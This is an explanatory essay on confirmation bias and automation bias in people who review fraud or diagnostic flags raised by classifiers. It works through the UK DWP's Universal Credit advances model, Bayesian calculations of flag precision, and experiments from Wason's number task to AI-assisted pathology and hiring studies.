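# Confirmation bias when people review a machine's flag

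## The setting: a classifier flags a case and a person checks it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, read and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes or suspects. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in people testing their own ideas. It is now a practical worry wherever an organisation uses a computer program to flag cases that may need action and has a person check each one first. Benefit offices do this with suspicious claims, hospitals with possible tumours on scans, and police forces with face matches. The organisation relies on the person to catch the program's mistakes, but many will get through if that person mostly looks for reasons why the program was right.

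### One request, from score to decision

In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on a low income or out of work, can ask for an advance to cover the time before their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025. It estimates that it lost between nothing and £60 million to fraud and error on advances that year. To find fraudulent requests, it uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "high risk of fraud" and everything else. Its developers trained it on the outcomes of past requests.

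Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new town claims the benefit and asks for £600 in advance. The classifier uses the data on her claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent, say 0.81. Somebody at DWP must have chosen a threshold, the score above which a case goes to a person; the barristers' magazine Counsel describes the system in these terms. DWP withholds most details of the model under freedom-of-information law, so the 0.81 and the threshold of 0.70 used here are both invented. Her score is above the threshold, so the system produces a flag, an output that marks the case as probably belonging to the class in question.

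The flag goes to a DWP employee, the reviewer. According to the official record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the reviewer considers all the available and relevant information and then approves or declines the request. The model does not decline requests by itself. If the reviewer approves, the woman typically gets her money a day later than she would have without the flag. If the reviewer declines, she does not get the money, but she can appeal or ask again. DWP decides separately on her claim to the benefit itself. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP said staff had refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, for a direct saving of less than £5 million, or at most about £700 a request.

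DWP does not tell the reviewer the score or that the model sent the case. It also mixes in requests that the model rated as low risk. DWP's fairness assessment of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), says the mixing is there "to safeguard against confirmation bias" and to count the frauds that the model misses. So the department thinks that a reviewer who knew about the flag might read the file differently. This is a precaution, and the assessment does not compare reviewers who knew with reviewers who did not.

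### How many flags are wrong

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows what a reviewer receives. Of 10,000 benefit claims, 200 are irregular, meaning that the claimant has no right to the money. A classifier flags 180 of the 200, so its recall, the share of irregular claims that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 claims that are in order, which makes 490 false positives, or flags on cases that do not belong to the class.

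| | Irregular | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 180 out of 670, or about 27%. It is this low because most claims are in order, but it surprises many people, who expect flags to be usually right when a tool catches 90% of irregular claims and flags only 5% of those in order. Before any flag, the odds that a claim is irregular are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. An irregular claim is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a claim in order (90% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18 and brings them to 18 to 49. This raises the probability that the claim is irregular from 2% to 27%. The flag therefore provides a lot of information, but the claim is still more likely to be in order.

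Precision therefore depends on the share of cases that are irregular as well as on the tool. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were irregular, the same classifier would raise 900 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, so two flags in three would be right. Precision has changed by about this much in a real programme. DWP also scores people on Housing Benefit, which helps with rent, and Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) compares the pilot with three years of use. The share of "high risk" cases with the wrong amount of benefit fell from two thirds in the pilot to one third in use. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, blames an underperforming algorithm. It may be right, but a drop in the share of wrongly paid claims could also explain the fall. With the recall and false-positive rate of the example above, precision would fall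 from two thirds to one third if that share fell from 10% to a little under 3%, even if the algorithm stayed the same.

Precision also depends on the threshold. Suppose the office in the example raises it, and the classifier now catches 70% of the irregular claims and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 238 flags, of which 140 are right, so precision rises to 59%. But it now misses 60 irregular claims, up from 20. An office that worries more about missing irregular claims than about checking extra ones will keep the threshold low and rely on its reviewers to reject the wrong flags.

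At a precision of 27%, the reviewers have 180 flags to uphold and 490 to reject. A reviewer who accepted every flag would refuse money to 490 people entitled to it. One who rejected every flag without opening a file would be correct 73% of the time but would make the whole process pointless, so raw accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's work.

The confirmation rate, the share of flags that reviewers accept, can also differ from precision. If the reviewers in the example accept all 180 correct flags and half of the wrong ones, they accept 425 of 670, or 63%. An office that treated their verdicts as the truth would report a precision of 63% when the real figure is 27%. DWP counts this way in its assessment, where a flagged request is a correct referral if the reviewer refused payment. By that measure, the model finds fraud at 2.9 times the rate in a random sample of requests. This figure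 is more believable because reviewers also judge the random sample, without knowing which cases came from where. If they could see the flags, they might raise the figure just by being more willing to refuse flagged requests.

The assessment contains some evidence that DWP's reviewers reject many flags where the model does poorly. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but reviewers refused the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often. The model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, with no real difference in refusals afterwards. Reviewers who simply followed the model would not produce the age pattern. But because these figures are based on the reviewers' own verdicts, they cannot show how many wrong flags reviewers still accept.

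### Confirmation bias and its three parts

The standard review, Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence "in ways that are partial to existing beliefs", expectations or a hypothesis in hand. Nickerson means something mostly unwitting. A prosecutor builds a one-sided case on purpose, as part of the job, while someone with a confirmation bias builds one believing that they are weighing the matter fairly. The bias doesn't require a personal stake either. Nickerson cites experiments in which people favoured a hypothesis they were only testing, even though its truth made no difference to them. So the idea can apply to a benefits reviewer, who gains nothing if the woman in the new town turns out to be a fraud.

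Imagine her file in an office that, unlike DWP, tells its reviewers about the flag and adds that the address looks doubtful. Bias could enter first through search, through what the reviewer goes to look for. In experiments by Snyder and his colleagues that Nickerson describes, people had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. They tended to choose questions to which a "yes" would count strongly for extroversion and a "no" only weakly against it. The reviewer would be doing much the same by combing the file for old addresses and mismatched dates and never ringing the landlord, who could confirm that the woman moved in last week. (Looking for support is not always a mistake; it depends on what else the search could have turned up.)

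Interpretation is how the reviewer reads evidence she already has. Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a school test, after leading one group to believe that she came from a well-off background and the other that she came from a poor one. The first group rated her work above her grade level and the second rated it below. A bank statement with almost nothing on it is also open to interpretation, because it could belong to someone who needs an advance or to someone who keeps her money in another account.

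Confirmation bias can also affect memory. When Deanna Kuhn asked people to recall one of their theories and the evidence she had given them about it, they tended to remember the two as agreeing better than they had. A reviewer who writes up her decision at the end of the day could likewise remember the file as more damning than it was. Nickerson doesn't mention memory in his one-line definition, but he includes it among the findings he reviews. The evidence for this effect is more mixed than for the other parts of confirmation bias. Some experiments find that people best recall what they expected, while others find that they best recall what surprised them.

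Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, uses the term more narrowly. He keeps "confirmation bias" for the choice of what to look for and calls the readier acceptance of agreeable evidence "biased assimilation", though he admits that the distinction is probably a lost cause. He gives an example from his own behavior. Expecting a search engine to echo the wording of a question, he asked Google whether Sheffield was a safe city and then whether it was an unsafe one. He got opposite answers and posted the result after that single try, but people who repeated the test told him that their answers did not differ. The broad sense is more useful for flag review, because a reviewer often has the entire file at hand and not much left to search for. Stafford's distinction still matters when reading experiments, because a finding that reviewers misjudge the evidence in front of them does not prove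 that they search for evidence in a one-sided way.

### Automation bias, and the question that remains

A reviewer can also accept a wrong flag without any of this, by hardly checking it. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and used the term for relying on automated cues as a substitute for careful search and thought. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, separates two kinds of error that can follow. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong directive without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. In the claims example, the 20 irregular claims without a flag never reach a reviewer, so of these two errors, reviewers can make only commission errors, on the 490 false positives.

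Skitka's report shows how common such errors can be. Eighty students worked through a simplified flight simulation, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. In six of a hundred events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it in 3.92 of those six on average; 23% followed it every time, and only one student never did. But the aid was right 94% of the time, and students who had it responded correctly to more of the hundred events than those who did not (about 89 against 84). Following the aid was therefore a decent policy overall. Following flags that are right 27% of the time would be a terrible one, so we can't assume that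 the students' error rate would apply in a benefits office.

We also can't tell from the counts alone what the students were thinking. They may never have glanced at the gauge, or they may have seen it and discounted it. The study of pilots suggests that inattention may not be the whole explanation. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots using an automated cockpit system were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there, when they described how they had reached their decisions. That looks like the memory part of confirmation bias, although the pilots could equally have put the story together afterwards to justify what they had done.

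The difference matters because the two biases can lead to the same refusal. One reviewer glances at the woman's referral and declines it, while another spends half an hour on her file but opens only documents that could count against her. Automation bias explains the first refusal but not the second reviewer's one-sided search, for which the reviewer must have had an idea to confirm. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) gives a familiar example from hiring, in which a recruiter forms an early opinion of an applicant and then reads the application for whatever supports it. The recruiter forms that opinion independently, whereas the reviewer starts with no view of the woman, only a program's flag on her request. Does such a flag act as a hypothesis that the reviewer then tries to support?

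## When looking only for support is a mistake

Looking for support is often a good way to test a hypothesis, so treating a flag as a hypothesis need not do much harm. A reviewer who searches a flagged claim for signs of fraud may find none, and then she has caught a wrong flag. Her search goes wrong when she looks for things that would be in the file even if the claim were honest, or when she finds no signs of fraud and doesn't count that as evidence against the flag.

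### Guessing a rule about three numbers

The best-known experiment on confirmation bias, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), did not involve machines. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed it. He asked them to use as few sets as they could and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

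Wason's rule was that the numbers had to increase. Six students gave it at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. A first-year student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. She got a "yes" each time and announced that each number was two more than the last. All her sets followed both her rule and Wason's, so she could not learn from his answers which was right. She could have found out by trying 2 4 7, which breaks her rule but would still get a "yes".

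The 22 students who first announced a wrong rule had tried 3.7 sets on average before announcing it, compared with 8 for the six who succeeded. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no sets that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set a student tried still fitted that rule in more than half of the cases. The first-year student announced much the same idea in three new wordings before she found the answer, after 17 minutes.

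### When testing for a "yes" works

Wason had chosen a rule that this method could not find. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, asked what would have happened with other rules. They call the students' method a positive test strategy, which means testing cases that you expect to have the property in question. Suppose the rule had been "three even numbers". The student who believed in adding two would have tried 1 3 5 because it fitted her guess, heard "no" and dropped the guess. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower than her guess, only a positive test could have shown her the mistake, because any set that broke her guess would also have broken the rule.

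For fixed rules like these, positive tests cannot refute a wrong guess if, and only if, everything that fits the guess has the property. The guess is then wrong only because it leaves other cases out, as "add two each time" does when the rule is "increasing numbers".

People rarely know beforehand how their guess relates to the truth, so Klayman and Ha worked out which kind of test is likelier to expose an error. If a guess covers about as many cases as really have the property, the comparison is simple:

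chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (share of cases without the property ÷ share with it)

A positive test checks a case that the guess includes, and a negative test checks a case that it leaves out. If one case in 50 has the property, a positive test is 49 times as likely as a negative test to refute the guess. Klayman and Ha argue that most things people investigate are rare, which would make positive testing a sensible habit.

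The formula applies to flag review because a classifier's flags amount to a guess about which claims are irregular. In the claims example, 490 of the 670 flagged claims are in order, so checking a flagged claim exposes a mistake 73% of the time. Checking an unflagged claim exposes one 0.2% of the time (20 in 9,330). The gap is wider than the formula gives because this classifier flags over three times as many claims as are irregular. Sending people the flagged claims is therefore an excellent positive test, but it cannot reveal the irregular claims that the classifier missed.

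Once the reviewer opens the file, she is testing a narrower guess, that this particular claim is irregular. Klayman and Ha discuss a similar case, Snyder's extrovert interviews. "Are you shy?" is a positive test of the idea that somebody is an introvert, and it works because an outgoing person can say no. Asking a suspected extrovert how he would liven up a party is also a positive test, but it reveals little because introverts can answer it just as well. Klayman and Ha conclude that the mistake is treating an uninformative question as an informative one. A reviewer can look for what she would expect in an irregular claim, as long as she would be less likely to find it in a claim that is in order.

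### What a finding is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, give it in its odds form:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if the flag is right, divided by its probability if the flag is wrong. A ratio above 1 supports the flag, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. Even a finding that is very common when flags are right doesn't support the flag if it is equally common when flags are wrong.

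In the example, a flagged claim has a 27% chance of being irregular (odds of 180 to 490). Suppose the reviewer can either check the claimant's documents against one another for discrepancies or ask the employer for its pay record and see whether it matches the claim. The percentages in the table are illustrative.

| Finding | Among the 180 right flags | Among the 490 wrong flags | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the flag is right |
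|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents show a discrepancy | 80% (144) | 50% (245) | 1.6 | 37% |
| Documents show none | 20% (36) | 50% (245) | 0.4 | 13% |
| Employer's record differs | 90% (162) | 10% (49) | 9 | 77% |
| Employer's record matches | 10% (18) | 90% (441) | 0.11 | 4% |

A discrepancy raises the probability that a claim is irregular only to 37%, because half of the wrongly flagged claimants also have one. If the reviewer refused every claim with a discrepancy, she would refuse 144 irregular claims and 245 that were in order. The employer's record separates the two groups much better. If she refused only the claims where that record didn't match, she would refuse 162 irregular claims and 49 that were in order. After a discrepancy, a matching record lowers the probability from 37% to 6%, assuming that within each group one finding does not make the other more or less likely.

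Looking for a discrepancy is still a fair test if the reviewer accepts both results. Clean documents should lower her estimate to 13%. Her estimate would stay at 27% on average, since she can't expect in advance that the evidence will move it in a particular direction. But if she counts a discrepancy as support and ignores clean documents, her estimate will stay at 27% when she finds nothing and will average 33% across all 670 claims. That makes her too suspicious overall, even though she read each discrepancy correctly.

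### Counting the flag twice

Reviewers can also give too much weight to a finding that the classifier has already used. Suppose a recent change of address appears in 60% of irregular claims and 6% of claims that are in order (these figures are also illustrative). If someone picked a claim at random from all 10,000, a new address would be strong evidence of irregularity, with a likelihood ratio of 10.

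Our reviewer is looking at a claim that the classifier flagged. The classifier takes changes of address into account, so many of the claims it wrongly flags are from people who have just moved. Among flagged claims, a new address might appear in 65% of the right flags and 60% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.08, and the new address raises the probability only from 27% to 28%. If the reviewer treats the address as independent evidence and applies the ratio of 10 a second time, she gets 79%.

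A reviewer who does not know which features the classifier uses will find it hard to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The file seems to support the flag, and in a sense it does, since the classifier used the same data. Economists use the term correlation neglect for a related mistake, treating overlapping pieces of information as if they were independent. They have found it in experiments where nobody had a reason to prefer one answer over another.

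The record of the new address is still worth checking for errors. If a clerk entered the wrong date for the move, the flag may have no basis, and merely noticing the address in the file would not reveal that.

### Searching until something turns up

Besides its likelihood ratio, the employer check has the advantage that the reviewer knows before she starts what would count against the flag. In an open-ended search, she looks through the file for anything that seems wrong. Suppose each document in an innocent file has a 10% chance of containing something odd, such as a misspelt name or an unexplained payment. If she reads ten documents, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.9^10, or 35%, so she will find at least one odd item in 65% of innocent files. With twenty documents, the figure is 88%.

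Odd items may well be more common in irregular files. If each document in an irregular file has a 20% chance of containing one, at least one will turn up in 89% of irregular files with ten documents. The likelihood ratio for finding something odd is then 89 to 65, or about 1.4, which raises the probability that the flag is right from 27% to only 33%. Finding the same odd item in a single document she had chosen beforehand would have raised it to 42%.

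The number of odd items in a file matters more than whether a reviewer finds one. In ten documents, an irregular file would contain two odd items on average and an innocent one would contain one. A reviewer who reads all ten and finds exactly one odd item should therefore lower her estimate that the file is irregular from 27% to 20%. It would take unusual discipline to draw that conclusion just after finding something odd. If she stops reading as soon as she finds the item, she cannot draw it, because she never learns that the rest of the file was clean.

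A reviewer with a thick file can nearly always find something that fits a wrong flag, just as Wason's students could keep producing sets of numbers that fitted a wrong rule.

### Do flags invite this kind of search?

These calculations show what one-sided search would cost, but not that flags bring it about. The argument that they do can be put in four premises:

1. A flag gives the reviewer one hypothesis, that the claim is irregular, and no account of how a claim in order could have been flagged.
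2. People with a single hypothesis in mind look mainly for what they would expect to find if it were true.
3. In a flagged file they will often find it even if the flag is wrong, because the classifier's mistakes are claims that resemble irregular ones.
4. They then count it as support, without asking how often it appears in claims that are in order.

If all of this is true, reviewers will accept wrong flags that they could have caught with a different check that took no more work. The most certain of these claims is that right and wrong flags resemble each other, since that follows from how a classifier works, while the others are claims about psychology.

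The best evidence that people fail to ask about the alternative comes from work that Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo began in 1979. They gave people two facts, two competing hypotheses and a choice of statistics. Most people chose statistics that could not help them decide, a habit the researchers named pseudodiagnosticity. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the result with a story about a diver who finds a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle and wants to know whether it comes from Coral Island or Shell Island. Students could uncover two of the percentages describing each island's pottery. To learn anything from the wide mouth, they needed the figure for both islands (61% on Coral, 66% on Shell). Only about a fifth to a quarter of them chose such a pair in the first round. Many others would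 have learned that 61% of Coral's pots have wide mouths and 52% have curved handles, and could have taken this as evidence for Coral without knowing that both figures are higher on Shell.

The students played four rounds and learned after each whether they had named the right island. In the group that received only this feedback, all 41 students who had picked a useless pair in the third round and still been right picked a useless pair again in the fourth. Doherty and colleagues made other students uncover a third figure, which completed the comparison. Among students who had picked a useless pair and been wrong in the first round, 22 of the 39 who saw the third figure then switched to a useful pair, compared with 9 of the 44 who did not see it. A reviewer who declines a claim for a poor reason and happens to be right could likewise be falsely reassured about her reasoning, and she seldom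 sees the missing comparison.

Medical training doesn't seem to stop people from looking only for support. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment by Kern and Doherty with 65 advanced medical students. A patient had a fever and a rash, and 84% of people with disease A get the rash. The students could ask for one more percentage. Only 11 of them asked for the rate of the rash in disease B on both problems.

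The same paper also shows that the problem can easily disappear when people are given the alternative. Skov and Sherman asked people to find out whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo, and listed how common each feature was in both. With the two figures side by side (10% of Gloms wear hula hoops, against 50% of Fizos), people mostly asked about the features that best told the creatures apart. In an experiment by Trope and Mackie, people wrote informative questions only when the experimenters named the alternative. This fits the premise about flags, because a reviewer usually knows what she is meant to suspect but has to work out the innocent explanation herself.

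Crupi and colleagues object that most of the choices called pseudodiagnostic were reasonable. Take a patient who has two symptoms, the first of which occurs in 65% of people with disease A. Somebody who knows nothing about disease B should treat every possible percentage for that disease as equally likely, and so assume 50% on average. The first symptom then favours A, at 57%. On these assumptions, learning how common the second symptom is in disease A helps most. It improves the chance of a correct diagnosis by about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for the supposedly right answer, the rate of the first symptom in disease B. In one experiment with these numbers, 59% of people made the more useful choice. When the first figure was 35%, most people chose not to learn more about disease A, which was again the better choice. Crupi and colleagues conclude that these experiments cannot show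 that people are bad at judging evidence, but they don't claim that people are good at it.

The objection is strong against the medical problems, and probably against the pot too, once a student has uncovered the first figure. It applies less well to flags. A reviewer has no reason to assume that half of the wrong flags have a given feature, since the classifier picked those claims partly because they have it. In the new-address example, assuming 50% instead of the true 60% would give her an estimate of 32% instead of 28%, which is a small error. But if the file had five such features, each independent of the others, she would reach 58% when the right answer was 35%.

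All these experiments asked people to judge which hypothesis was true, while a reviewer has to decide what to do. According to *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012), earlier research suggests that people search better when choosing between two courses of action. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how poorly reviewers search.

### Choosing a source that leans one way

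A reviewer often has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask about. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) tested such choices with 344 people. A computer drew a ball from an urn of orange and green balls, and participants could earn $10 by guessing its colour. They knew the mix in the urn, so they had a reason to expect one colour. Before guessing, they picked one of two computerised advisers, each biased towards a different colour. The experimenters fully explained these biases.

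In half of these problems, the advisers sometimes gave false reports. When 70% of the balls are green, the adviser biased towards green is better because it always reports green balls correctly and errs only on some of the orange balls, which are rarer. Following it gives the right answer 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the other adviser. So in this case it is better to consult the source biased towards the answer you already think is more likely.

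In the other half, the advisers never lied but sometimes reported nothing. One identified 70% of green balls and 30% of orange ones, and the other did the reverse. Someone who hears nothing will guess green anyway, so an adviser is useful only when it reveals an orange ball. The adviser biased towards orange does that more often, so it is now the better one, leading to 91% correct guesses against 79% for the other.

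People picked the better adviser 64% of the time when the advisers could lie and 52% of the time when they could stay silent but not lie, which is about chance. They understood the task, since they chose correctly 89% of the time in simpler control problems where one adviser was plainly better. Charness and colleagues could match about 70% of them to a consistent rule, allowing for two slips in twelve choices. Of these, 35% always or nearly always chose the adviser that leaned towards what they already expected, 35% chose correctly throughout, and 17% consistently went against their expectation. People don't care what colour a ball is, so a wish to be proved right cannot explain the results.

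Flag review often resembles the problems with silent advisers. For example, a fraud register may usually have an entry on an irregular claimant but rarely clear anyone, while a landlord can usually vouch for a genuine tenant but rarely expose a false one. A reviewer who would otherwise refuse the claim should ring the landlord, because only good news could change her mind. If she would otherwise pay, she should check the register. If only 27% of flags are correct and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should lean towards paying, so it is better to look for support for the flag in the register. She must then treat an empty register as a reason to pay. Looking only for support is a mistake when she starts from the belief that flags are usually right, because she then leans towards refusing and should ring the landlord instead.

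### The reply that following the flag saves effort

Reviewers have hundreds of files and little time, and the classifier has already done some of the work. They are right to use its flags to choose which files to open, as the comparison of 73% with 0.2% shows. Within a file, there is also some case for looking only where the flag points if the best check is slow. For example, when a claimant needs a small advance today, it may not be worth asking an employer who takes three weeks to answer.

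But it does not justify a poor check when a better one takes no longer. If the reviewer had time to check only the documents or only the employer's record, and decided on that result alone, she would make 281 mistakes in 670 claims with the documents and 67 with the record. Klayman and Ha suggest that people fall back on positive tests when a task is mentally demanding, which would explain why busy reviewers use them but would not justify the choice.

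Saving effort isn't the whole explanation either. The people in the urn experiment could take as long as they needed over each choice. Many of those who chose badly knew which rule they were following and thought it was a good one, and some defended it with careful but mistaken reasoning about probabilities. Those who chose badly also tended to do worse on tests of reasoning. If reviewers are like them, giving them more time per file would help less than one might hope.

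None of these experiments included a flag, and they leave the first premise largely untested. Wason's students were attached to their own ideas. Of the 22 who announced a wrong rule, 18 included in it the reason they had given for their first set of numbers. The people who interviewed a supposed extrovert got their hypothesis from an experimenter who had asked them to test it. A reviewer gets hers from a program she may distrust, and she may have formed an opinion of the claimant before she notices the flag.

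## Whose hypothesis is confirmed: the machine's or the reviewer's own

A reviewer who has formed an opinion of a claimant before she notices the flag may accept the flag if it agrees with her and dismiss it if it doesn't. Many researchers call this confirmation bias too, although the hypothesis she protects is her own. In its guidance on AI, Health Education England, a training body for the National Health Service, uses the term for "accepting AI-derived information uncritically when it agrees with the clinician's intuition". It uses "rejection bias" for dismissing a recommendation because it contradicts that intuition. Most experiments on confirmation bias with AI also study people who already had a view, so we may learn little from them about a reviewer who has only a flag to go on.

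### One request, two predictions

Suppose the woman who moved to a new town applies to an office that shows its reviewers the flags. The reviewer opens the file, sees a tenancy agreement dated last week and thinks the request is honest before noticing the flag.

If the reviewer adopts the flag as her hypothesis, she will go back through the file for signs of fraud, find the nearly empty bank statement and an old address on a payslip, and decline the request. If she favours her own opinion, she will decide that the program reacted to the move, and approve the request. If the request had looked suspicious to her from the start, she would have declined it either way, so experimenters can separate the two biases only by looking at cases where the machine contradicts the person.

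The two kinds of bias also lead to different mistakes. Among the 670 flagged claims in the earlier example, a reviewer who looks for support for every flag could wrongly refuse any of the 490 claimants whose claims are in order. A reviewer who favours her own opinion will pay most of those whose files looked fine to her. But she will also pay claimants whose files are tidy but whose claims are irregular, and refuse honest claimants whom the classifier flagged and she also found suspicious. Asking for her judgment before she sees the flag would keep the flag from influencing that judgment, but might also make her reluctant to change it.

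A false confirmation occurs when a person's first view is wrong and a machine strengthens it by making a similar error. *AI and XAI second opinion* notes that such errors seem extremely difficult to detect. To the reviewer, a false confirmation looks just like a case that she and the machine both got right, so she lacks the reason to look again that a disagreement would give her.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

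The most detailed test of false confirmation comes from pathology. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test works only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If the estimate is too high, the test may give a false negative. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye, and they often disagree.

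Rosbach and colleagues had participants rate images on their own and then, two weeks later, with a prediction from an image-recognition program. They used a real program's mistakes instead of inventing them. The program detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made many errors in the others.

In the first of two steps to test for false confirmation, they took cases in which the final estimate was more than five percentage points off, and in which the participant's first estimate, the program's prediction and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. Participants' final estimates were closer to the prediction when their first estimates had been close to it. Each extra point between the first estimate and the prediction went with an extra 0.61 points between the final estimate and the prediction.

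Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that people with no preference for agreement could produce the same result. For example, a pathologist might always move her estimate 39% of the way towards the program's. If her first estimate is 40% and the program's is 50%, she ends at about 44%, 6 points short of the program's. If the program's is 80%, she ends at about 56%, 24 points short. The gap is four times as large even though she gave both predictions the same weight.

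The second step therefore measured how much weight the participants gave to the program and to their own first estimate. It used cases in which both their first and final estimates were wrong:

| Distance between program and first estimate | Cases | Weight on first estimate | Weight on program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 points | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

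Rosbach and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias led pathologists to give the program more weight when it agreed with them. The way they selected the cases makes this less certain. For example, a pathologist might first say 20% when the true value and the program's estimate are both 60%. If she follows the program, her final estimate is right and the case drops out of the analysis. If she stays near 20%, the case stays in. Leaving out people who followed good advice far from their own view makes such advice look less influential than it was. This could not happen in the other group, where the program was always wrong, so anyone who copied it stayed in.

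A simpler measure in the same cases shows a smaller difference. On average, participants moved 55% of the way from their first estimate to the program's when the two were close, and 49% of the way when they were not. The paper gives no significance test for this comparison. Participants were also more confident when the estimates were close (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale), possibly because experts and programs tend to agree on easy images, where people would feel confident anyway.

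Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred after three quarters of that time. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse, but the coefficient from the first step fell from 0.65 to 0.56. Participants also relied more on the program, moving 55% of the way to it instead of 49%. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias took over and that hurried pathologists followed the program whether or not it agreed with them.

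That may well be true, but the fall in the coefficient isn't separate evidence for it. The imaginary pathologist who always moves 39% of the way has a coefficient of 0.61. If she hurried and moved 44% of the way, her coefficient would be 0.56, though she would still have no preference for agreement. Rosbach and colleagues would have had to repeat the second step for the hurried and unhurried cases to find out whether the preference had weakened, but they repeated only the first.

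They took their definition of false confirmation from Rikard Rosenbacke, who studied medical professionals judging the risk of recurring ear infections. By their account, hardly any of his participants changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors. But the participants had made those errors before they saw the AI's answer, so we can't say that the AI caused them, only that it failed to correct them. A false confirmation does harm by making people surer of a mistake, which matters most if they would otherwise have kept checking.

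### Psychologists, recruiters and people judging symptoms

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) looked at discrete choices instead of percentages. Mental-health professionals and psychology students read a description of a patient, made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that contradicted their diagnosis. If reviewers behave like this, we can expect them to reject many of the wrong flags that conflict with their own reading of the file. Bashkirova and Krpan similarly say that practitioners could correct a faulty AI, but they are less sure that an unbiased AI could correct practitioners.

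A person may also form a view of a case from a stereotype before reading the file. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for decision-makers following an algorithm's advice mainly when it fits what they already believe about a group. Their participants judged teachers using a prediction that other evidence contradicted. The researchers found no general tendency to follow the algorithm, but participants followed the prediction more often when it forecast poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The pattern was similar when the prediction came from a human expert. It did not appear when the researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, so it is uncertain whether it holds for officials.

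Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach looked for selective adherence in hiring. They showed 260 German-speaking participants eight applicants for each of two jobs, with scores that supposedly came from an algorithm. Most participants had no experience in personnel work. For half of the participants, Turkish applicants scored 10% lower than equally qualified Germans. Participants could change any score. Those who saw the biased scores made about a quarter more changes, and on average participants raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the Germans'. Even so, only 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores said afterwards that the algorithm had favoured Germans.

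The evidence that prejudice affected who followed the algorithm is very weak. The researchers compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with how much each person changed the scores for each job. Only one of the six correlations was significant, at −0.156, and it accounts for about 2% of the variation. If the six tests were independent, at least one would give a result this strong by chance about 7% of the time. The measure of score changes also added up changes to all eight applicants in either direction, so someone who marked down every Turkish applicant could have the same total as someone who marked them all up. The reported p-value of 0.012 is consistent with a correlation calculated across all 260 people, half of whom never saw a biased score.

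In Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues' *What's the Difference?* (2026), the machine contradicted people often enough to show how they dealt with disagreement. Each of 81 participants without medical training read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice they believed to be an AI's then agreed with them in four cases and contradicted them in the other four. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when it contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Participants found a human-like voice more trustworthy than a machine-like one, but the type of voice made no detectable difference to their decisions, although the researchers had expected the human-like voice to have more influence.

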